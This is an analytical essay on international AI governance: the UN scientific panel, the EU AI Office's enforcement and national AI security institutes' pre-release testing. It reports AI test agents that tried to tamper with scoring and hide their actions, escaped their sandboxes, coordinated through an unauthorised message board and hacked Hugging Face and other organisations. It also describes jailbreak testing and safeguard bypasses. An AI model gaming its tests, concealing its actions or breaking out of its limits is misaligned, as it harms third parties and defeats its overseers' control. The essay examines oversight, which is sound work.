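António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and in September 2024 the member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact. They took another eleven months to agree on the terms. The General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

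| Date | At the United Nations | At the labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Guterres convenes the advisory body | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact | OpenAI releases o1-mini |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the panel and the Dialogue | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| February to April 2026 | The Assembly appoints the panel, which first meets in March | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
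| July 2026 | The panel publishes its first report; the first Dialogue meets in Geneva | OpenAI's agents escape a test and attack another company |
| September 2026 | The panel publishes its first short brief; the Security Council discusses frontier AI | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| November 2026 | A committee of the Assembly splits over an AI resolution | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra |

Setting up the panel took far longer than writing its report. Almost seventeen months passed between the Compact and the panel's appointment on 12 February 2026, partly because three UN bodies had to screen more than 2,600 candidates. The panel published its report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. That was 21 months after the Compact, long enough for METR's time horizon to grow eightfold even if it doubled only every seven months.

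Governments decided what the UN panel could discuss and who would sit on it before anyone began to write, whereas the physicists behind CERN had a plan before governments formally met.

### A vote the United States lost

In February 2026 the United States requested a vote on the list of panel members, although no country had asked for a vote in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but objected to its Russian member because of his links to a state-owned bank.

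America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, and so did China and Russia. Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, called the panel an overreach. Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, she said, as AP (2026) reported. (Two Americans sit on the panel all the same, a professor in Minnesota and a retired one from Colorado.)

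The American objection could not stop the panel because no country has a veto in the General Assembly, whereas the Soviet Union had been able to veto the atomic plan in the Security Council. Outvoting the United States did little to hinder the panel, which needs almost nothing from it. An inspectorate, however, would need American cooperation, which the Assembly cannot compel by majority vote.

### What the panel may do, and who pays for it

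Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their findings are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For instance, they can report that a safeguard fails but not recommend that governments require a different one.

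Governments do not approve the panel's text. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that it had full discretion over the contents and that its members broadly agree with the findings, though they may not all endorse every point. This gives it more freedom than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

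The panel's 2025 terms allow it to discuss only non-military uses of AI. Its first report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons, and even chemical and biological risks where they concern armed forces. The exclusion probably made consensus easier, but it removes some of the uses that governments worry about most.

The panel also reviews existing research rather than doing its own. It does not test new models, so it relies on others to measure their capabilities. Because it cannot demand data from companies, it can learn about an unreleased model only what the developer or an invited evaluator such as METR chooses to publish.

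The panel's money comes at least partly from voluntary contributions. The secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body, for contributions without which the panel could not have done its work. The secretariat lists twelve people, two of whom handle fundraising and logistics, and nine more from UN agencies served as rapporteurs. A small budget suits a group that mostly reads and writes, but it would not pay for the laboratory staff or computing time needed to test frontier models. A donor that disliked a report could also decline to fund the next one.

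### What the first report found

The main warning from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI capabilities. Most of the report's figures on progress come from public benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that researchers designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. On a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

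These tests are losing their value, partly because models do so well on them. A benchmark on which every model scores 95% cannot show which is the most capable. Models may also have memorised the answers in training, or may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and compared this unfavourably with the independent assessment of medicines and aircraft.

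This leaves governments with what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act on it. The report describes measures that would ease the dilemma, though not resolve it, such as continued monitoring after release, deeper access for trusted evaluators, and incident databases.

Other findings concern who controls the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies produced 91% of the total. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel thinks that developing AI now takes so much money, electricity and talent that coalitions of countries may have to pool theirs.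 This comes close to endorsing a multilateral institution to build AI, but the panel made the remark in passing and did not compare designs for one.

Little of this was new to specialists, and the panel openly acknowledges how much remains unknown. For instance, employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel could not say whether gains on single tasks lead to economy-wide growth. It counted dozens of rules and standards for AI but found little evidence that any of them work, which is a problem for a body meant to inform governance.

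Parts of the report were also out of date within weeks. It described AI systems in laboratory settings that had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Later in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel addressed the attack in its first thematic brief, on the loss of human control, which WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) dates to 21 September. A delay of about two months is respectable for any scientific body, and with only a yearly report, governments would have waited until May 2027 for the panel to address the attack.

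### A faster report from a smaller group

Another group of experts began publishing similar assessments before the panel existed. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition came out in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second edition on 3 February 2026, nine days before the General Assembly appointed the UN's experts.

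More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's second edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, 2026). In late 2025 the report began to include shorter updates between editions, because a yearly edition went out of date too quickly. The UN panel now does the same with its briefs.

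The safety report appeared sooner because it took fewer steps to set up. The Bletchley governments needed a host, a chair and a list of willing experts, while the UN needed a compact, a resolution, a worldwide call for candidates and a recorded vote. Freedom from line-by-line approval cannot explain the difference, because the UN panel has the same freedom. Now that the panel exists, it need not be much slower than the safety report's experts, and it won't have to repeat most of those steps until its members' terms end in 2029.

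The two efforts overlap a good deal. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, and the panel's report cites the safety report more than once. A government that has read one report learns little more about the dangers of frontier models from the other. The UN panel covers more topics, including farming, schools, minority languages and the welfare of children, and its members include people from countries that seldom have a say in such reports, such as Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

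### Twenty-two leaders ask for an institution

By September 2026 some governments wanted more than assessments. On 21 September Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched an appeal at UN headquarters, which Stubb's office published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes its three requests:

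- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

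Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison goes further than the call itself, which is only for governments to "explore" the idea and includes no thresholds or right of entry.

Twenty-two leaders had endorsed it within days, among them those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, as well as von der Leyen for the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, and press lists of the signatories do not mention Russia either. Those five are the permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto. Most frontier labs also have their headquarters in the United States, China or Britain. The call therefore asked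 companies to accept mandatory tests without the signature of the governments best placed to mandate them. (It remained open for others to sign.)

Two days later, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The meeting was a briefing and produced no new obligations. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

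### Washington, Beijing and the November vote

The United States told the Council that it would discuss AI but would not be governed by the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump said in New York that America was far ahead of China and everyone else, and intended to stay ahead. The American position is consistent with the February vote and makes sense for a government that believes it is winning. It may make less sense if accidents like the Hugging Face attack become common, since American firms would be among the victims.

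China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. According to the Russian technology site CNews, he said the opposing position serves certain major powers' attempts to keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". When the Assembly appointed the panel, China had asked it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. China gives up little by supporting a larger UN role as long as that role consists of aid and discussion. Verification would also apply to Chinese labs. China did not sign the September call, which is some reason to doubt that it wants verification, although it may have had other reasons for not signing.

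The two governments did reach a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents that September, without the UN. Agreement between two parties was evidently easier than agreement among 193, and these two together hold about 90% of the computing power the panel counted.

The rivalry extended to the panel itself in November, when Russia proposed a resolution to support the panel and the Dialogue, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The resolution, put to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few companies and states and called for wider access to the technology for developing countries. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru, while the United States and the European Union objected. It passed by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*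 (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42.

In February, 117 countries had voted to appoint the panel. This resolution, though nominally in the panel's favour, received 79 votes, and the EU, one of the panel's strongest supporters, opposed it. Russia's deputy ambassador accused Western countries of using tricks to delay important decisions. More likely, they disliked the resolution's sponsors and its passages on sharing technology. The panel's authority rests on its reputation for staying out of such disputes, so becoming the subject of one did not help it. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

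In late November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks that would include every region, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). This is ambitious, since the UN took almost a year to agree on the terms for a panel and a conference. His second term ends on 31 December 2026, so somebody else will have to hold governments to the target. The next scheduled occasion to do so is the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, where the panel will present its next annual report.

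### What it means to include everyone

*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 people. No other AI forum comes close to that. The UN's trade and development agency has counted 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance elsewhere. Their citizens use the same models and often face risks that developers overlook. The panel notes that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Testers in California are also unlikely to look for the panel's example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might work through mobile payments in a local language.

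Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks the UN should concentrate on cross-border problems and leave the rest to national or regional bodies. Her example is incident monitoring, where every country could report to one system and learn from it instead of building its own. This is a good candidate because the system becomes more useful with each new member, whereas a joint laboratory mostly becomes harder to run. It also requires less of governments than inspection does, although companies would still have to disclose what went wrong.

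Including every member state slows the process and makes it harder to focus. Members want different things from AI, and some would gain from faster development. A conference that has to satisfy all of them tends to discuss subjects from farming to human rights, with the control of frontier models only one among many. Changing the arrangement is also slow. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review the bodies' mandates only in 2027 or 2028.

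The UN's universal membership has not secured the participation of the United States, the country that matters most. Nighat Dad, a former UN adviser on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only the leading companies and their home governments can slow the race. Oweke called persuading Washington to take the UN seriously on this "an extremely uphill task". He also complained that the labs urge governments to cooperate on safety but have not taken part meaningfully when the UN discusses it.

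A smaller membership would not have solved this, because the 22 leaders who signed the September call could not bring in the United States either. But a smaller group can act without the United States. The Netherlands, home of ASML, is one of the signatories, so the group could begin to attach conditions to chipmaking equipment. In the General Assembly, the same proposal would have to get through a debate with the countries it targeted.

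## Public oversight of frontier models: the EU AI Office and the AI security institutes

The UN's panel depends on what developers choose to publish, but the European Union's AI Office and national AI security institutes can find out more. The AI Office can require companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to hand over information, though it has only begun to build its own testing facilities. The national institutes test new models themselves, often before release. Britain's institute has experienced testers but no right to demand a model. Only the AI Office is multilateral, since it belongs to the European Commission and enforces a law that 27 states share.

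### A law that had to catch up with ChatGPT

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems by their intended use and set strict duties for uses such as hiring, but it had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models before they reached a deal in December 2023. Developers' duties under those rules began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

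Enforcement thus began five years and three months after the proposal. Part of the delay was deliberate, because companies needed time to prepare. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, recalls a very cooperative approach from the supervisors during that last year. (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI, and Mätzler's firm represents developers of it.)

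Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The Commission can adjust that threshold without a new law.

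The Act leaves the practical details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. It came out in July 2025, about two months late, and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter asks a company to do roughly the following:

- It writes down in advance which serious risks it will look for, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do if a model comes close to that level.
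- It sends the AI Office a report on each new model, with the results of its tests.
- It reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in another way that it meets the same duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The code's main weakness is that each company largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

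### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office usually starts by requesting information from the developer. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and that the developer risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that it may do so before the model's release.

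The Commission can require a model's developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine.

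The Commission takes these decisions itself. Member states advise it through a board, but none can veto a request or a fine, so a government that wanted to protect its national champion would have to lobby instead. In this respect, the AI Office is better placed than ITER's Council or the UN Security Council.

The AI Office's capacity is more doubtful. In 2025 the Commission said the office had just over 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. They also promote AI and handle other parts of the AI Act. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. It is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission has given no details of these environments.

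For now, the AI Office mostly has to check paperwork. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups and several researchers, who point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much compute a developer used and what its evaluations found. Engineers and contractors can already use a secure inbox to report a developer and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Their reports could be valuable, since inspectors who know what to ask for need far fewer experts of their own.

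### From the first questions to a formal case

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first requests on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler, or on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. A second set dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models already in use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later confirmed that some of the most advanced developers had received questions.

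By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more. Accounts differ on when the questions about the break-ins were sent. etailment reports that formal requests were under way by mid-September, whereas Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the approach to October. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

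The replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* on the French site KultureGeek. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies, and nobody has been fined.

The Act may not cover the break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it does. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but it also obliges developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from *developing* them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks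 during internal research.

That reading seems reasonable for a model that the company sells or will soon sell in Europe, but it is much weaker for one that the company never releases. If the exemption prevails, the AI Office will have no authority over a model during the months when its developer understands it least.

### How a government team tests a model

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, after its summit at Bletchley Park. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Its pre-release tests follow a fairly standard course:

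1. The developer gives the testers remote access to a model that is nearly finished, sometimes with its safety filters switched off so that they can see what the model itself is capable of.
2. The testers put questions to it on subjects such as biology and chemistry and compare the answers with those of experts.
3. They let it act as an agent in a simulated computer network, where it can attempt a cyberattack without harming anyone.
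4. Specialists try to get round its safeguards. A trick that does this is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests.
5. The team sends its findings to the developer, which can fix problems before release.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. The institute cannot stop it.

Testers have to repeat agent tests many times, because the same model may behave well in one run and badly in the next. If a model does something dangerous in 5% of runs, a team that runs the test ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With a hundred runs, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Rare behaviour therefore takes a lot of computing time to find, and testers often have only a few weeks.

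The institute's first trends report, published in December 2025, covers two years of results. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises the main findings. Models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier. The length of cyber tasks they could finish without help was doubling roughly every eight months. Testers got past every system's safeguards, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

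The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install. The tests were simulated and OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were off, so the figures describe the model rather than the product that customers use. Still, the UN panel cannot establish such facts itself, and a company might be slow to publish them.

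But the institute did not publish the result until 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model and too late for outsiders to influence the decision.

### A network with no right of entry

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed an international network of such institutes. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises, in which several teams give the same model the same tasks, sometimes in different languages. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, so they didn't need to ask the developer for access. They found that small differences in test setup can change the score. Governments would need to agree on these details before they could base a rule on any score.

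The network is close to the first phase of Belfield's International AI Agency, but it has no treaty and no power over developers. Its members do not have to share their findings, and a member with early access to a model cannot necessarily extend that access to the others. The network works well enough for developing methods, which requires little more than goodwill. Access to unreleased models depends on the companies and, as became clear in 2026, on their government.

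Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the British until American authorities had tested them. An American official said this was standing policy for new frontier models from American companies.

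The British government lobbied against the policy, and on 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could again test models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute's scientists were by then evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied, "When you’re reliant on someone else’s technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

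The interruption lasted about six weeks, counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Even Britain, a close ally with the most experienced testers in the field, needed talks between ministers to regain access. Kenya, a founding member of the network, would presumably have found this harder. The AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers, and a company that wants European customers cannot simply cite a request from Washington as a reason not to comply. Nobody has yet tested what would happen if American and European authorities gave the same company contradictory orders.

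### What the test agents did

Anyone who judges public overseers by results also has to ask how well the companies oversee themselves. The events of summer 2026 reflected poorly on the companies' self-oversight. The July attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI gave several hundred agents cybersecurity tasks in an internal evaluation. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later reviewed what went wrong. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible, and the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. Some tried to interfere with the scoring or hide what they had done. Many reached Hugging Face while searching the internet for anything that might help.

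Hugging Face, the victim, reported the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. On 30 July Anthropic revealed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. An outside testing partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. The attacks were fairly simple and relied on weak passwords and poorly protected services. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour.

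Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, blames the incidents on bad engineering. He called them "totally preventable" and said the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, sees the Hugging Face attack as a real-world case of the cheating and deception that researchers had already observed in controlled tests, and expects more such cases if AI development continues on its current path.

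LeCun is right that a properly isolated sandbox would have stopped both companies' agents, and Anthropic's misconfiguration was a plain mistake. His claim that the agents did what they had been asked to do is less convincing, because nobody had asked them to tamper with the scoring or cover their tracks. His explanation also assumes that companies will learn to build tight sandboxes faster than models learn to escape them, but AI developers, as he himself complains, often understand little about cybersecurity.

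The disagreement matters less for oversight than it seems to. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, argues in *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* (The Indian Express) that talk of what a model "wants" distracts from the company that tested it badly. She favours mandatory testing, incident reports and legal liability. If LeCun's diagnosis is correct, the case for an inspector is quite strong, because it is much easier for one to check whether a sandbox is connected to the internet than whether a model is trustworthy.

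### Pauses and promises

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for a time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August, and the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and its external cybersecurity evaluations for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced another pause, this time in further training of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

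These were real sacrifices for companies in a close race, and no public body had ordered them, but they were short. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the press reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1. The new model may well have been safer, but OpenAI itself decided when it was safe enough to proceed.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee oversee safety. The term "self-police" in the title of AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) is accurate, because the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on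 Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The EU already legally required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

An auditor with steady access could be more useful than an AI Office that mostly reads documents. But the company would still choose and pay the auditor, and could presumably end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

### Three days in June

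The US government can act much faster when it wants to, as it did when it cut off foreign access to Mythos. On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received an order under export-control law to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

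The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

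Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what its letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). According to MeriTalk, these were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether. They had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

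| Step | Starting point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Public release of Fable 5 | 3 days |
| Withdrawal of the US order | The order | 18 days |
| First EU information requests | Start of enforcement powers | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Formal EU case over the test intrusions, if it opens as expected | OpenAI's disclosure in July | 5 to 6 months |

Washington acted quickly because it could use an existing law and needed nobody else's agreement, but it may have been wrong. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models, some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the danger, but it also reports that the government's testers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If these reports are accurate,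 hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product because of a fairly minor flaw. A body that had to gather evidence before acting might have avoided this, but it might also have left the model in use for months if the danger had been real.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help with the tests, and computing time. Within three weeks, American testers gained better access than many institutes have negotiated in years.

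The Commission could not have achieved the same result. It can remove a model from the European market, but it cannot stop a company from running that model in California, where a test agent might escape. Foreign governments had no say in the American order, and when to restore their access was up to the US government and Anthropic.

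## How slowly international bodies decide, and why

In June 2026 the US government took three days to act against Fable 5, whereas the European Union had needed more than five years to go from proposing an AI law to being able to enforce it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. The comparison fits much of the evidence, but it does not explain why some international projects began work within two years and others took decades.

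### The cases compared

| Case and starting point | To agreement | To operation | From a known problem to a fix | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, from the declaration of 1945 | 11 years | 12 years | 6 years (Iraq's secret programme to the Additional Protocol) | Agreement |
| CERN, from the Lausanne proposal of 1949 | 3½ years | 10 years | 3 years (amended convention) | Construction |
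| Intelsat, from Kennedy's commitment of 1961 | 3 years | 4 years | 4 years (end of Comsat's majority) | Agreement |
| ITER, from the Geneva summit of 1985 | 21 years | 49 years, as now planned | 6 years (management reforms) | Construction, then agreement |
| Human Genome Project, from the US report of 1988 | 2 years, without a treaty | 2 years | 9 months (Celera's launch to the new plan) | Funding |
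| EU AI Act, from the proposal of 2021 | 2 years 8 months | 5 years 3 months | 2 years 8 months (ChatGPT to the first duties for general-purpose models) | Agreement and transition |
| UN scientific panel, from the advisory body of 2023 | About 2 years | Under 3 years | None yet | Agreement |
| EFAI, from the announcement of 2025 | 1 year | At least 16 months, as planned | None yet | Agreement |

The starting dates are debatable. If the count starts in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN, governments agreed on the IAEA in under three years. The table also leaves out institutions that governments never created, such as the Atomic Development Authority, which the UN commission backed in a majority report in 1946 after about six months.

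The time from a known problem to a fix is probably the most worrying delay for AI. It was roughly three to six years in most cases where governments had to agree on the change, and nine months in the genome project, where five laboratory heads could make the decision. An AI institution would have to revise its rules and tests far more often than any of these bodies did.

### Where the time went

Decision latency has several parts. People have to recognise a need, governments have to agree on what to do, and parliaments may have to ratify the agreement. Then somebody has to provide money, hire staff and complete construction. When circumstances change, members have to amend what they agreed.

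Ratification causes less delay than its reputation suggests. It took fifteen months at CERN, but staff started digging in the meantime. It did not delay Intelsat, because the treaty took effect on the day it opened for signature. In most cases, reaching agreement took much longer, usually because an important government did not want the deal or wanted a different one, and a clause that speeds up ratification does not solve that problem.

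Funding was the main cause of delay in the genome project. Sulston proposed a faster plan in December 1994 but did not receive the money for his centre's larger share until May 1998. Staffing has mattered more in the recent cases. The UN took six months to choose its panel after agreeing on the terms. According to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, the EU AI Act's scientific panel of 60 experts was in place only in June 2026, two months before enforcement began, and the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people.

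Lawmakers negotiated the AI Act for two years and eight months, and then allowed another two years and eight months before enforcement.

National governments can be slow too. Parekh describes a bipartisan bill on mandatory safety testing that two members of the US Congress drafted in April 2026. Five months later it had stalled along with dozens of others, and the chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote on AI legislation before 2027. Officials issued the order against Fable 5 quickly because they could use a law Congress had already passed.

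### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis explains both kinds of delay in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group whose consent is needed to change the status quo. In Washington, the veto players include both chambers of Congress and, normally, the president. In a body that decides by consensus, every member is a veto player.

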